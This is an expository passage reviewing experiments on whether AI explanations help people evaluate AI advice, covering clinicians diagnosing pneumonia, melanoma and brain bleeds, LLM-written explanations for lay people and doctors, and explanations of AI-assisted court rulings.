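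Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but are better at evaluating plain step-by-step traces. The results support part of this. Students found the faulty step more often with plain steps than with a plan, and the difference is large even for a small study. Subproblems were almost as good as plain steps. But the plain format did not help students notice that something was wrong, since they noticed between 92% and 96% of the faulty traces in every format.

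The false-alarm figures are much less certain. The plain format produced two false alarms, compared with five each for the plan and subproblem formats, and a gap of three responses could easily be due to chance. The tests also differed slightly between formats, because only the subproblem and template traces had errors planted in the factual questions.

Students' preferences were less misleading than the overall vote suggests. They most often said that the plain format made errors easiest to detect and that subproblems made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. Students did well with both formats when they had to find the faulty step. Plans won the overall vote by only two students, so a designer should ask people which format helps them with a particular task and then test whether it does.

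## Evidence from medicine and the courts

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and little depended on their answers. Doctors might use explanations better, because they can recognize a sound reason for a diagnosis. Patients and people who lose court cases have to live with a decision, so they may need an explanation to judge whether to contest it.

### Doctors with a biased model

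In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when an AI is using bad reasons. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. When an AI helped, it rated how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see heatmaps of the chest X-rays, which marked the areas the AI based its rating on.

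Some ratings came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover.

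A clinician looking at a heatmap has to notice that the bright patch covers bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model is judging the patient by his age. A written explanation such as "rated as pneumonia mainly because the patient is over 80" would have been easier to reject, but the experiment did not include one.

### What explanations add to good advice

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to remove this guesswork. Their system distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It names the features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines them on the picture. Clinicians diagnosed pictures first on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. *Which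 explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which neurosurgeons read brain scans, with saliency maps as the explanation.

The table compares these two experiments with Jabbour and colleagues' results for models that were not deliberately biased:

| Participants | Accuracy alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
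| 457 hospital clinicians | About 73% | About 76% | About 77% |
| 116 clinicians diagnosing melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

As with lay people, most of the benefit came from the advice. The further gains from explanations were not statistically significant for melanoma or the brain scans.

Chanda and colleagues' explanations had a much larger effect on how clinicians felt. Confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and trust in the AI's diagnoses by 18%. More trust could have been appropriate, since the AI alone scored 81%, well above the clinicians. But they trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones, even when the system displayed its uncertainty. They also agreed with 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations and 63.0% when they didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. Everyone saw the explanations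 last, so familiarity with the task may account for some of the extra confidence.

A later eye-tracking experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find a gain in accuracy. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 pictures, and explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with showing the AI's diagnosis alone, or about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The gain did not clearly depend on experience, whereas in the earlier experiment more experienced clinicians had benefited slightly more.

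The kind of explanation can matter too. In 2022, 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong on two of them. Some saw boxes around the abnormal areas, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with a typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The boxes made physicians accept advice faster whether it was right or wrong, but physicians who saw them did not rate the advice as significantly more useful. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

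Doctors' opinions of explanations are weak evidence of how explanations affect them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) studied doctors prescribing for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found no correlation between how useful they found the explanations and how often they followed the AI.

### Good advice that doctors reject

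Doctors frequently reject correct advice from AI, whereas lay people in the earlier experiments often followed wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied 125 people who looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 CT scans. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors and medical trainees. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan.

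Rejecting right advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. This was partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans, which gave them four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health* that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. Someone who is right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88% with this help. This improvement includes the benefit of receiving the right answer, so it overstates what the annotations add. The annotations saved no significant time, perhaps because doctors had to check them.

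Other studies suggest that doctors' reluctance to follow AI is common. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart traces. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, even though both can be based on the same evidence, such as a shadow on an X-ray.

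An explanation that simply makes people follow an AI more often can therefore help doctors who reject too much good advice, but it is dangerous when the AI is biased, as it was in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

### Advice from language models

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied lay people and doctors with the same four kinds of AI help. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with an AI that was always right on ten. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with its help. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points:

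| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM's explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, adding the explanations would be better than showing the prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

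In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The LLM explained that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but it does not prove melanoma. A lay person could see the asymmetry and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each picture. Without AI, only 11.5% of their first choices were right. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. The LLM's explanations produced the smallest gain, 8.1 points below that of the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance. These explanations also made doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

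In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the finding that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did on the same task.

The doctors' resistance to errors is less impressive than it looks, however, because they were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could spoil few correct answers. They must also have rejected a good deal of correct advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the doctors put the right diagnosis first about a third of the time and included it among their three choices about 60% of the time.

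Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors with LLM explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. A hospital that always shows doctors the AI's opinion first may therefore lose some of the benefit of their expertise.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a more favourable result with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients. Some worked without AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring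 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but their figures do not show this clearly:

- Radiologists with step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time. Those with a single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct.
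- GPT-4 itself was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One extra right answer is worth up to 5 of the 7.2 points.
- The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for the quality of the advice. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, though this left out many of the cases where GPT-4's help could have made a difference.

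The clearest result is that radiologists given a list of five diagnoses followed the first one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. Designs that show evidence for several answers could have the same problem, because the right answer may not be among them.

### A tested record or reasons for each patient

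In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope to anyone who wants to check an AI's advice on an individual patient. They trusted validation more, which means testing the AI thoroughly on patients it has not seen, both where its developers trained it and elsewhere.

One argument against explanations is that heatmaps leave doctors to guess what the AI found in the highlighted area. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume the AI used it, but the AI may have responded to a surgeon's pen mark. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and warn that it can lead doctors to read their own reasoning into the AI's. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation the AI has found for a cause. It also cites the view that clinicians care more about using information from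 trustworthy sources than about understanding how those sources produced it.

Defenders of explanations reply that a good record doesn't help a doctor who disagrees with the AI about a particular patient. If she knows only that it is right 90% of the time, she can't tell whether this patient is among the other 10%. If she knows that it diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow on the left lung, she can object that the shadow is an old scar. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* (2025) argues more broadly that performance figures alone cannot guarantee fairness or reliability, so people must be able to question how a model reaches its decisions. Chanda and colleagues accept the need for validation, but designed their explanations to name specific features so that doctors would not have to guess.

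The experiments support using validation as the main safeguard. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study still followed the model even with explanations that exposed its bias. Testing the model on patients over 80 who did not have pneumonia would have revealed that bias before any doctor used the model.

But validation can also miss a model's mistakes. Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, gives the example of hospital records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on these records may learn to underestimate women's risk. If the test records contain the same missed diagnoses, the model's mistakes will count as correct. An explanation showing that the model lowers its risk estimate for women would at least give developers a reason to examine the records.

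How much explanation to require may also depend on the circumstances. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of the arguments, describes the position that explanation is needed more when the stakes are higher and when the AI decides more by itself. Some authors would accept less explanation where specialists are so scarce that patients would otherwise get no expert care. That is reasonable if the system is well tested, but there would also be fewer doctors there who could notice its mistakes.

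### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

Doctors can reject an AI's advice, but someone who loses a court case can only accept the ruling or appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third had no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) gives the results on seven-point scales:

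| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations moved people from distrust to roughly the middle of the scale, and many probably still wanted to appeal. The change came mainly because people felt that the court respected them by taking their need to understand seriously. This feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

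Respect is a good reason to explain a ruling, but it doesn't make the extra trust warranted. A court can explain a wrong ruling as respectfully as a right one, and someone imagining a case has little evidence to check the ruling against. To apply Jacovi and colleagues' test, researchers would attach the same kinds of explanation to sound and unsound rulings and see whether trust fell for the unsound ones.

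The difference matters because appeals are one way courts correct their mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people lose AI-assisted cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. If 60% of people appeal, whether or not the ruling was right, 60 of the wrong rulings get a second hearing. If reassuring explanations lower the rate to 45% for everyone, only 45 do. An explanation that let people recognise errors would reduce appeals among the 900 people whose rulings were right and increase them among the 100 whose rulings were wrong.

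EU law requires explanations partly to help people contest decisions, but in the Dublin experiment, explanations made people less inclined to appeal. That would be good if the rulings were sound. But if a court judged its explanations by how few people appealed, it could end up favoring the ones that best hid its errors.
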